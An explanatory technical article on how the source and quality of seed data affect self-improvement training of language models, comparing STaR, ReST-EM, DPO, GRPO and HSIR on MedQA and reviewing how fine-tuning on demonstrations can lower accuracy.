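# How the source and quality of seed data affect self-improvement in language models

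## Seed data and the self-improvement loop

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training sets the probability of each possible next token. In self-improvement, the training text comes from the model itself. The model attempts many problems, an automatic checker marks the attempts, and further training makes the successful ones more likely. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires the process to run without people annotating or correcting data along the way, and to repeat, with each pass building on the one before. Its definition allows help from other models and from automatic checkers.

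Before self-improvement begins, developers usually fine-tune the *original model* on a small set of worked examples, the *seed data*. The original model may have had only pretraining (next-token prediction over a very large body of text), or developers may already have trained it to follow instructions. Each seed example pairs a problem with an answer and a *trace*, the written reasoning (or, for a model that operates software, the sequence of actions) that leads to the answer. Fine-tuning on these examples produces the *seeded model*.

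People can write seed data by hand, but worked reasoning is slow and expensive to produce, so developers often use models instead. The examples can come from a stronger model, a weaker and cheaper one, or the same model that will train on them. A model that supplies examples or scores is a *teacher*, and the model that trains on them is its *student*. Training a student on a teacher's outputs or token probabilities is *distillation*. Seed data is *self-distilled* when the model writes its own examples, usually with hints or sample solutions in its prompt.

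### Why the seed step comes first

The automatic check, or *verifier*, typically compares an attempt with a known answer or runs a unit test on code. It can only check attempts in a form it can read. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) extract the final answer from a fixed format and count a response as wrong if they find no valid answer in it. A model might therefore reason well and still score zero because it rambled or put the answer in the wrong place.

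GPT-3 was an early and rather extreme case. In its raw form, it mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not know when to stop. For *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 tasks by hand, used them as examples in prompts, and had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 more instructions and matching outputs. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this generated data. Its score on unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. However, one of the researchers checked a sample of 200 generated examples and found that only 58% of the outputs were correct. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning what a response looks like.

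Some of the model's attempts must be correct as well as readable. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, known as *pass@k*, is $1-(1-p)^k$. With ten tries, this is 97% for $p = 0.3$ but under 10% for $p = 0.01$, so a weak model produces no usable traces for most problems. In *STaR*, an early attempt to run the loop on written reasoning, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the small model GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic. Similarly, one line of theory in the survey by Yang and colleagues treats self-improvement as "sharpening", a shift of probability towards good outputs that the model could already produce, if only rarely.

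A model that guesses blindly on a four-option multiple-choice question will get at least one correct answer in ten tries about 94% of the time. A verifier that checks only the final letter will accept that answer along with the nonsense reasoning attached to it. Zelikman and colleagues identified this as an unsolved weakness of their method.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The seed step uses *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of given example outputs, token by token. For a problem $x$ and an example output $y$ of $T$ tokens, drawn from the seed set $\mathcal{S}$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

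$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{S}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the example, given the problem and the tokens so far. A token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model to change most where the example differs from what the model would have written. The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, so who or what wrote the seed data can matter even when every example is right.

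### One round of the loop

Zhong and colleagues describe a current version of the full procedure. They start with a small seed set and a much larger set of problems that have known answers but no traces. For MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, they had the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 write traces and discarded those with wrong answers, which left about 9,300 examples. They used a random 1,000 as the seed data and added the rest to the larger set, with the traces removed. After the seed step, one *round* goes as follows.

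1. The current model writes $K$ attempts at each problem in the larger set ($K = 10$ in their experiments).
2. The verifier compares each final answer with the known one.
3. The correct attempts, traces included, go into a new training set, together with the seed data.
4. SFT on this set produces a new model, which writes the attempts in the next round.

This is *filtered self-training*. In step 4, fine-tuning restarts from the original model rather than the model that wrote the attempts, because continuing to fine-tune the latest model tends to cause overfitting. The seed data is mixed back in to guard against model collapse, a decline that can follow repeated training on a model's own output.

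The two best-known predecessors of this procedure use seed examples differently. In STaR (2022), the seed was a handful of worked examples (ten, for instance) in the prompt, and the model was not fine-tuned on them beforehand. The model gave one answer per problem by greedy decoding, always taking the most likely next token, and each round retrained the original model on the correct answers. Failed problems contributed no training data, so Zelikman and colleagues added a second attempt with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. They then removed the hint and trained on the resulting trace as if the model had found it unaided. With hints, the accuracy of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

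*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes ReST-EM, which replaced the single greedy answer with 32 random samples per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem. It kept at most ten correct samples for each problem so that easy problems would not dominate the data. It too restarted from the original model every round, but mixed in no human-written solutions. Singh and colleagues also tried continuing from the last model. This did about as well as restarting on the programming problems they trained on, but substantially worse on a separate programming test.

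The two papers disagree about how to get solutions to harder problems. Zelikman and colleagues found random sampling counterproductive because it produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning, so they preferred hints. In preliminary trials, Singh and colleagues found that hints led to many such answers, while sampling worked well. Their PaLM 2 models were far more capable than GPT-J, which may explain the difference, though neither paper tests this.

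### Learning from wrong attempts

Filtered self-training throws the failures away. Preference training puts them to use. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the standard method, DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, adapted it to the loop by pairing a correct attempt $w$ with an incorrect attempt $l$ at the same problem. The loss for one pair is

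$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(w)}{M_t(w)}-\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(l)}{M_t(l)}\right)-\alpha\,\frac{\log M_\theta(w)}{|w|}$$

where $M_t$ is the model at the start of the round, $M_\theta$ is the model in training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. The first term shrinks as the correct attempt gains probability relative to the incorrect one. The second is the SFT loss on the correct attempt, divided by its length. Each round continues from the last checkpoint, with no return to the original model.

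Using failures produced a large gain in Pang and colleagues' main test. Llama-2-70B-Chat began at 55.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One round of SFT on correct attempts raised its score to 65.2%, while one round of the paired loss raised it to 73.1%, or only 61.8% without the second term. They also observed that SFT on correct attempts raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much, presumably because the two kinds of text look so alike. They suggest this may be why SFT helped less than the paired loss.

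*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RL, for short) likewise trains on successes and failures, but draws fresh attempts all the time. A common algorithm is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. In the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The *advantage* of an attempt is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

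$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt if the attempt's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model, which is initially the starting model.

GRPO starts from the seeded model and keeps updating it. *DeepSeekMath* tested whether fresh attempts matter by comparing two kinds of filtered self-training on a small model. One used attempts sampled only from the initial fine-tuned model, while the other sampled from the model as it changed. They performed similarly early on, but the second was clearly ahead later. On-policy distillation, a related method, also trains the student on text it generates, but a teacher provides probabilities at each token instead of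 a single reward.

According to Yang and colleagues, the choice among these methods now depends largely on the type of feedback, with SFT used for a simple filter, DPO for rankings, and GRPO or a similar algorithm for numerical rewards. Many systems combine them, typically with an SFT warm-up followed by preference training or RL.

### A small example

Suppose a seeded model makes four attempts at each of three problems. It solves problem A every time, problem B once, and problem C never.

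| Problem | Correct attempts | Filtered self-training keeps | Pairs for DPO | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 4 traces | none | all 0 |
| B | 1 of 4 | 1 trace | 1 correct attempt against 3 incorrect | +1.73 for the correct attempt, −0.58 for each incorrect one |
| C | 0 of 4 | nothing | none | all 0 |

For problem B, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt receives an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73. For problems A and C, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

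Filtered self-training thus gets four of its five new traces from A, a problem the model had already mastered. DPO and GRPO learn only from B. STaR uses one greedy answer per problem, so it would keep a trace for A and probably no others, unless a hint helped the model solve B or C. No method that relies on unaided attempts can learn from C, but a developer can supply a solution, as Pang and colleagues did by adding the human-written solution to the correct set.

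### Starting accuracy and later gain

Seed data can affect the accuracy of the seeded model before any self-improvement. It can also affect the gain, which is the accuracy after later training minus the seeded model's accuracy. Zhong and colleagues report both on MedQA for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, which scored 38.10% after the seed step.

| Later training | Where training starts | Final accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
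|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, 3 rounds | Original model each round, seed data mixed in | 38.49 | +0.39 |
| ReST-EM, 3 rounds | Original model each round, seed data mixed in | 45.48 | +7.38 |
| DPO, 3 rounds | Last checkpoint each round | 43.91 | +5.81 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | Seeded model, then continuous updates | 46.34 | +8.24 |

STaR's accuracy fell to 35.98% in its first round. On a test of 1,273 questions, that is 27 fewer correct answers, which could be partly chance. All four runs used the same seed set, so the differences between them reflect the training method and can't be used to judge the effect of a different seed set. Measuring that effect requires seeding the same original model from different sources and keeping the later training fixed. The comparison should also include the original model's accuracy, since fine-tuning on seed data can lower it.

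A high starting accuracy does not guarantee a large gain. A seeded model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50%, and so does one that solves every problem on half of its tries. Under GRPO the first model has nothing to learn from, because every group of its answers is either all correct or all wrong, whereas most groups from the second contain both successes and failures. Pass@4 would distinguish the two models, with scores of 50% for the first and about 94% for the second.

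The measured gain also depends on which test researchers use. An *out-of-distribution test* uses problems of a different kind from those in training. Zhong and colleagues, for example, train a model on grade-school mathematics and test it on medical questions. A seed that raises scores on the training task may leave scores on such a test unchanged, or may lower them.

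## One model seeded from four sources

Zhong and colleagues seeded one model, Qwen2.5-3B, from four different sources and then trained each seeded model further in the same ways. This design can separate a seed's effect on starting accuracy from its effect on later gain. The seed from a weak teacher led to by far the lowest starting accuracy but a fairly ordinary gain, while the seed that the model wrote for itself led to good starting accuracy and almost no gain. However, these are single runs on one medical test, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

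### The four seed sets

The original model was the three-billion-parameter "instruct" version of Qwen2.5, so Alibaba had already trained it to follow instructions. Each seed set had about 1,000 examples on the same MedQA questions, with one trace per question and a correct final answer every time. Only the writer of the traces differed:

- DeepSeek-R1, the strong reasoning model behind the seed data in the main experiments
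- QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team
- Qwen2.5-1.5B, a weaker model that had already been through its own seed step on DeepSeek-R1 traces and scored 38.10% on the MedQA test
- Qwen2.5-3B itself, with three DeepSeek-R1 examples in its prompt as demonstrations

The seed step was short. Three passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 32 come to about 94 updates of the model's parameters.

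Each seeded model then went through one round of STaR, ReST-EM or HSIR, a method that Zhong and colleagues propose. All three methods retrain on a mixture of the seed data and the seeded model's own attempts, so the seed can influence the final model both directly and through those attempts. With ReST-EM, the influence through the attempts is probably larger, because in the runs with QwQ-32B seed data, the mixture averaged 37,900 examples, of which only about 1,000 were seed data.

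### How HSIR works

HSIR modifies ReST-EM. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the correct attempts came from easy questions, and that many correct attempts contained repetitive reasoning. HSIR adds one step to address each of these two problems.

1. To get more attempts at hard questions, it searches every failed attempt for an intermediate step that states the correct answer. It cuts the attempt off there, inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, and has the model write a final answer five times. The correct ones join the training data.
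2. To remove repetition, it scores how varied the reasoning in each correct attempt is and discards the low scorers. The score comes from the model's internal representations of the text at its middle layer. Repetitive steps have similar representations, which lowers the score.

The first step is weak on multiple-choice questions because it uses the known answer to decide where to stop, and a rambling attempt may mention the right option for no good reason. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the model wavers between two options, writes that "perhaps the answer is D", and then settles on C. The correct answer is D, so the method cuts the trace there and keeps the shortened version. Among the questions that a model failed in all ten tries, nearly 70% had at least one try that reached the correct answer along the way.

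### Results after one round

The table gives accuracy on the MedQA test in percent. The figures in brackets are gains over the seeded model in the same row.

| Source of seed data | Seeded model | After STaR | After ReST-EM | After HSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.02 | 49.25 (+0.23) | 55.22 (+6.20) | 55.70 (+6.68) |
| QwQ-32B | 50.04 | 49.25 (−0.79) | 54.77 (+4.73) | 55.70 (+5.66) |
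| Seeded Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.50 | 43.36 (+0.86) | 47.18 (+4.68) | 48.00 (+5.50) |
| Qwen2.5-3B itself | 48.70 | 47.53 (−1.17) | 49.80 (+1.10) | 50.17 (+1.47) |

With the weak teacher's seed, the model started 6.5 points behind the version seeded by DeepSeek-R1. It then gained 4.68 points in a round of ReST-EM, almost exactly as much as with the QwQ-32B seed. Even after that round, the weak teacher's version scored lower than the DeepSeek-R1 version had at the start.

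The self-distilled seed, by contrast, started only 0.3 points behind the DeepSeek-R1 seed and finished 5.4 points behind. A developer comparing the two seeded models before self-improvement would have had no reason to prefer either. The self-distilled seed's lead over the weak teacher's seed also shrank, from 6.2 points to 2.6. If each had gained as much in a second round as in the first, the weak teacher's seed would have moved ahead, but Zhong and colleagues ran only one round.

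STaR changed scores by about a point or less in either direction, whatever the seed. The seed's effect on later gains therefore appeared only with methods that could produce a gain.

Zhong and colleagues don't report pass@k for the four seeds, so we don't know how many questions each seeded model could solve in ten tries. The self-seeded model may have produced fewer correct attempts than the others, or it may have produced plenty but learned little from them because they resembled what it could already write.

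### How large the chance error is

The MedQA test has $n = 1{,}273$ questions. For a model with true accuracy $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 1.4 points when $p$ is near 50%. A difference between two models has a standard error about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 2.0 points, if their errors are independent. A comparison of two gains involves four measured accuracies, so its standard error is about 2.8 points. Differences smaller than roughly two standard errors could easily be chance.

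| Comparison with the DeepSeek-R1 seed | Difference (points) | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher's seed, starting accuracy | −6.52 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Weak teacher's seed, ReST-EM gain | −1.52 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Self-distilled seed, starting accuracy | −0.32 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Self-distilled seed, accuracy after ReST-EM | −5.42 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Self-distilled seed, ReST-EM gain | −5.10 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

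The choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the weak seed's low starting score or the self-distilled seed's low final score. Whether it could explain the self-distilled seed's smaller gain is borderline. The weak seed's gain was ordinary and showed no shortfall against DeepSeek-R1's, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. The data are compatible with a true gain up to about 7 points smaller than DeepSeek-R1's, or modestly larger.

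This calculation probably overstates the margin of error, because all the models answered the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. Comparing them question by question removes much of that shared variation. *MedJev* (2026), an evaluation of a medical decision model, reports a 95% interval of 69.8% to 75.3% for the model's MedQA accuracy, which implies a margin of about 3.9 points if two such models were compared independently. The paired comparison with Qwen3.5-9B had a margin of only about 2.5 points. A similar reduction for the four seeds would make the self-distilled seed's small gain fairly convincing, but checking this would require question-level results, which Zhong and colleagues don't give.

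The formula also leaves out the randomness of training. The attempts are sampled at random, so a second run would produce different ones. With the DeepSeek-R1 seed, for example, STaR's accuracy over three rounds went from 49.25% to 50.82% and then to 47.76%. The gains from HSIR fell in the same order as those from ReST-EM, which is somewhat reassuring. But both methods started from the same four seeded models, so an unlucky seed step would have affected both.

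### The missing baseline

Zhong and colleagues conclude that low-quality seed data "significantly degrades performance". They give no score for Qwen2.5-3B before the seed step, so the claim can only mean that the model did worse with this data than with the other seeds. The weak teacher's examples may have harmed the original model, or helped it less than the other seeds did.

The closest published baselines come from an earlier paper with the same first two authors, *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (2025). On the same 1,273 questions, it reports 62.14% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 60.17% for the original LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. After the seed step with DeepSeek-R1 traces, the newer paper reports 62.45% and 64.57%. If the two papers' scores are comparable, the seed step added only 0.3 points to the Qwen model and 4.4 to the LLaMA model. The earlier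 paper gives no score for the 3B model.

Even this comparison is shaky, because the two papers scored their models differently. The earlier one used lm-evaluation-harness, a standard toolkit that normally compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. The newer one extracted the answer from each model's written response, so formatting mistakes lowered the score.

Other measurements of the 7B model vary widely:

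- Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026), in *HealthContradict*, used the same toolkit and obtained 64.49% for Qwen2.5-7B, which they list without the "Instruct" label.
- *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) gives 53.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,273 English questions.
- *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) gives 51.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the questions it classes as testing knowledge, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 50.9% to 58.9%.

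The seed step raised the 7B model's accuracy by 11 points or lowered it by 2, depending on which figure one picks. The prompt can matter even more than this range suggests. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat et al., 2025) reports multiple-choice accuracy averaged over four medical benchmarks, including MedQA. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 13.43% with a plain prompt and 31.24% with one that asked for reasoning. The 3B version scored 29.62% with the plain prompt, so the 7B model's low score with that prompt probably had little to do with medical knowledge.

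For the 3B model, the only MedQA figure I found close to a usable baseline is in *CLEAR* (2026), a study of how noise and ambiguity affect medical models. *CLEAR* reports 44.1% in a condition that seems to match the usual four options. If that is the right baseline, the weak teacher's seed lowered the model's score by a point or two, and the other three seeds each raised it by about 5 points. I would not put much weight on this comparison, given how much the 7B scores vary.

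### Correct answers and shared origins

All four seed sets passed the same check on the final answer, so the differences between them must come from the traces. A correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning before it is sound. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a teacher's traces and tested it on the same 1,273 MedQA questions. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, but the share of reasoning steps containing an error also rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The traces were also noisier when the answer was right, so filtering by answer would have let the errors through.

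The weak teacher's traces are the most likely of the four to have this problem. As a crude estimate, if a model either can solve a four-option question or guesses at random, an accuracy of 38.1% would mean that it can solve about 17% of the questions and that over half of its correct answers are guesses. The seed set may be better than this estimate, because the weak teacher had apparently already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same 1,000 questions.

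This also means that DeepSeek-R1 contributed indirectly to the weak seed. The self-distilled seed also relied on DeepSeek-R1 for its three demonstrations. Of the three sets other than DeepSeek-R1's own, only the one from QwQ-32B has no stated connection to it. The experiment therefore can't show how a weak teacher, or the model alone, would do without help from a stronger model.

### Changing the teacher for students of different sizes

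Zhong and colleagues also compared traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on students of three sizes. Each cell below gives two MedQA accuracies, the first with DeepSeek-R1 traces and the second with QwQ-32B traces.

| Training | 1.5B student | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data only | 38.10 / 40.22 | 49.02 / 50.04 | 62.45 / 61.12 |
| Seed data, then STaR | 35.98 / 39.35 | 49.25 / 49.25 | 61.19 / 61.82 |
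| Seed data, then ReST-EM | 41.63 / 44.38 | 55.22 / 54.77 | 64.18 / 65.43 |
| Seed data, then HSIR | 45.33 / 46.58 | 55.70 / 55.70 | 67.32 / 66.93 |
| All of the teacher's correct traces | 46.58 / 43.99 | 58.68 / 60.25 | 73.99 / 69.13 |

After the seed step, the 1.5B student scored 2.1 points higher with QwQ-32B as its teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, while the 7B student scored 1.3 points lower. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is due to a capacity gap, with the smallest student unable to absorb the reasoning of a model as strong as DeepSeek-R1 and learning more easily from a smaller teacher, while the 7B student needs more knowledge than the smaller teacher can supply.

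The first row fits this explanation, but none of its differences is much larger than one standard error. The other rows don't fit it well. When the 1.5B student trained on all the available traces, DeepSeek-R1 was the better teacher by 2.6 points, although the supposed gap was just as wide. After a round of ReST-EM, the 7B student did slightly better with QwQ-32B. The only difference clearly beyond chance is DeepSeek-R1's 4.9-point advantage when the 7B student trained on all the traces. That agrees with the second half of the explanation, but DeepSeek-R1 also supplied more examples, about 9,300 compared with 8,000.

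Response length might explain the first row equally well. With QwQ-32B seed data, the 1.5B and 3B students produced shorter responses than with DeepSeek-R1 data and scored higher. The 7B student produced longer responses, averaging 1,607 tokens compared with 1,428, and scored lower. Long responses are more likely to hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching an answer. Two teachers are too few to separate these explanations, particularly when they differ in much more than size.

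The gains also differed by teacher. ReST-EM added 3.5, 6.2 and 1.7 points for the three students, in order of size, with DeepSeek-R1 seed data, and 4.2, 4.7 and 4.3 points with QwQ-32B data. The 7B student gained more with QwQ-32B data partly because it started lower, and the 2.6-point difference between its two gains is within the noise.

### More seed data

In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues used all roughly 9,300 DeepSeek-R1 traces as seed data instead of 1,000, then ran one round of self-improvement.

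| Student and method | Start and finish with 1,000 traces | Gain | Start and finish with all traces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ReST-EM | 38.10 → 41.63 | +3.53 | 46.58 → 47.21 | +0.63 |
| 1.5B, HSIR | 38.10 → 45.33 | +7.23 | 46.58 → 50.90 | +4.32 |
| 3B, ReST-EM | 49.02 → 55.22 | +6.20 | 58.68 → 61.81 | +3.13 |
| 3B, HSIR | 49.02 → 55.70 | +6.68 | 58.68 → 63.71 | +5.03 |

With the larger seed set, the model started higher, improved less and finished higher in all four cases, so a small gain does not indicate a bad seed set. The gain may have been smaller partly because the full seed set included every question in the original collection. With only 1,000 seed examples, the model could still practise on about 8,300 questions for which it had never seen a trace.

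The pattern doesn't hold for every method. When HSIR supplied pairs of correct and incorrect attempts for DPO, the 3B student gained 6.75 points from the small seed set and 7.93 from the large one. This version reached 66.61% accuracy, the highest of any 3B model in the experiment.

### More rounds

The longer runs all used 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, so it is unknown whether the self-distilled seed would have fallen further behind or the weak one would have caught up. For the 3B student, most of ReST-EM's improvement came in the first round, which brought accuracy to 55.22%. The second and third rounds raised it to 56.25% and 56.48%. The 7B student went from 64.18% to 65.28% and stayed there. STaR never brought the 7B student back to its starting accuracy of 62.45%.

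In these runs, training on their own attempts gave the two smaller students most of the gain they got from a strong teacher's full set of traces, but gave the largest student only about a quarter of it. Training on all the DeepSeek-R1 traces put the 3B student 9.7 points above its small-seed start, and three rounds of ReST-EM gained 7.5 of those points without more teacher traces. The 1.5B student gained 7.4 of 8.5 points. The 7B student gained only 2.8 of 11.5, even though it was the strongest of the three and solved the most questions.

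Zhong and colleagues continued training the 1.5B student to five rounds. Accuracy rose and then fell with both STaR and ReST-EM, which they think may be due to overfitting on easy questions. With HSIR, accuracy improved in all five rounds, but by less each time.

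## How fine-tuning on demonstrations can make a model worse

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can make a model less accurate, even when every demonstration ends in the correct answer. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine small and medium-sized models on 8,000 correct mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy dropped in all three model families they tested, and Google's small Gemma-3-1B model kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy.

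In the seed step, the model can copy mistakes and bad habits from the traces, or pick up a teacher's style without the teacher's ability. Its own small errors can lead it into situations that no demonstration covered. It can also lose abilities that the seed data doesn't exercise, and its answers can become less varied.

### Copying wrong content

SFT treats every token of a demonstration as correct, so it reinforces mistakes just as it reinforces sound steps. Li, Cao and colleagues tested how much this matters in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct answers. They then damaged the traces in controlled ways and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each damaged set.

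Some changes altered the content of individual steps but kept their order. Others didn't edit the steps themselves but shuffled them, deleted some or swapped in steps from other problems. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
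| Phrases such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

(Li and colleagues list 56.7% for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2%, the figure they use elsewhere.)

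Traces with wrong answers were nearly as useful as traces with correct answers. Most of the 3.2-point difference comes from three questions on AIME 2024, a math competition with only 30 questions. Corrupting digits also did little harm until every digit was random.

Simple arithmetic may explain why the collapse came so late. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the digits are random. Where the correct digit is predictable, a model that fits the data perfectly gives it probability $1-c+c/10$ and gives each wrong digit $c/10$. At $c=0.7$, the correct digit is still by far the most likely, with probability 0.37 compared with 0.07 for each of the others. At $c=1$, all ten digits are equally likely and the model can no longer calculate.

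Breaking the structure of the traces was more harmful. After training on shuffled traces, the model began over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on traces containing steps from other problems, it referred to earlier work that didn't exist and wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Each step in this training data came from a correct trace, yet the model scored about 10 points lower than it had before training.

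These results don't show that errors in seed data are harmless. The wrong-answer traces came from a strong reasoning model and probably contained many sound steps. The student was also large enough to do the arithmetic before fine-tuning. A weak teacher's traces may have faults in both content and structure.

A few bad examples can do a lot of harm if they teach the model a habit. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, trained coding agents, models that fix software bugs by reading files and running commands over many turns. Every training trajectory ended in a fix that passed the unit tests, but some contained long loops of nearly identical actions. Training on the full set lowered a seven-billion-parameter agent's score on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real software bugs, from 13.3% to 11%. The same training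 without the looping trajectories, which made up 8.5% of the set, raised the score from 13.3% to 17%. On a test this small, the drop to 11% could be chance, but the six-point gap between the two training sets is less likely to be.

### Copying style without the skill

A model fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT can match its style without matching its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7B model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13B model's from 20 to 15.

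The imitation models had learned the style of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, in a second answer, 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the original model to 98% for the imitation.

Style is easier to learn than facts because it appears in every demonstration, whereas a given fact may appear only once. Gudibande and colleagues also warn that demonstrations full of facts the student doesn't know may teach it to guess. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce confident answers whether or not it knows the facts behind them.

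Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the two models' scores rose to 22 and 27, not far from ChatGPT's 31.

Distillation has since become much more effective, at least for reasoning. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces and raised its AIME 2024 accuracy from 16.7% to 56.7%. Conditions were more favourable than in 2023 because the student was much stronger, the demonstrations included the teacher's working, and a check had removed wrong answers. The tests were also in mathematics and code, which depend less on recalling facts.

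The student model's existing ability seems to have limited how much fine-tuning could help. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original models did when Li and colleagues took the best of 2 to 16 attempts. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and it improved little afterward.

Small student models can still pick up the style of reasoning without the skill. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on 8,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the share of responses in which the models reconsidered their reasoning rose from under 5% to about 75%. For the 1.5B and 3B models, these responses were around 2,000 tokens longer than the others. But accuracy fell, even for the 14B model, from 50% to 45%.

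More data helped, but smaller models needed more of it to recover. The 14B model was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 traces, while the 1.5B model needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its own. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B were still below their original accuracy after 220,000. A seed set of a few thousand long traces may therefore be large enough to change how a small model writes but too small to improve how it reasons.

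Fine-tuning on terse solutions can also make a model worse. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their 32B student on the short solutions that came with the original problem collection. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its average response shrank from 684 tokens to 515, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. The model had probably learned to skip steps it needed.

### Compounding errors

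During SFT, the model learns to predict each token from the demonstration text that precedes it. When it generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. A mistake can lead to a context that appears in none of the demonstrations. The model hasn't been trained to continue from there, so it becomes more likely to make further mistakes. In imitation learning, the study of how machines learn from demonstrations, this mismatch between training and generation is called *covariate shift*.

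Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their bound. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the student errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the teacher visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the student's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the teacher's, then

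$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because an early mistake can make every later step go wrong. If the student is equally likely to make a mistake at every step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. From then on, up to $T-t+1$ steps can go wrong. Adding these up over all steps gives $\epsilon(T+\dots+2+1)=\epsilon T(T+1)/2$. If the mistakes cluster at the start, the total can reach $T^2\epsilon$.

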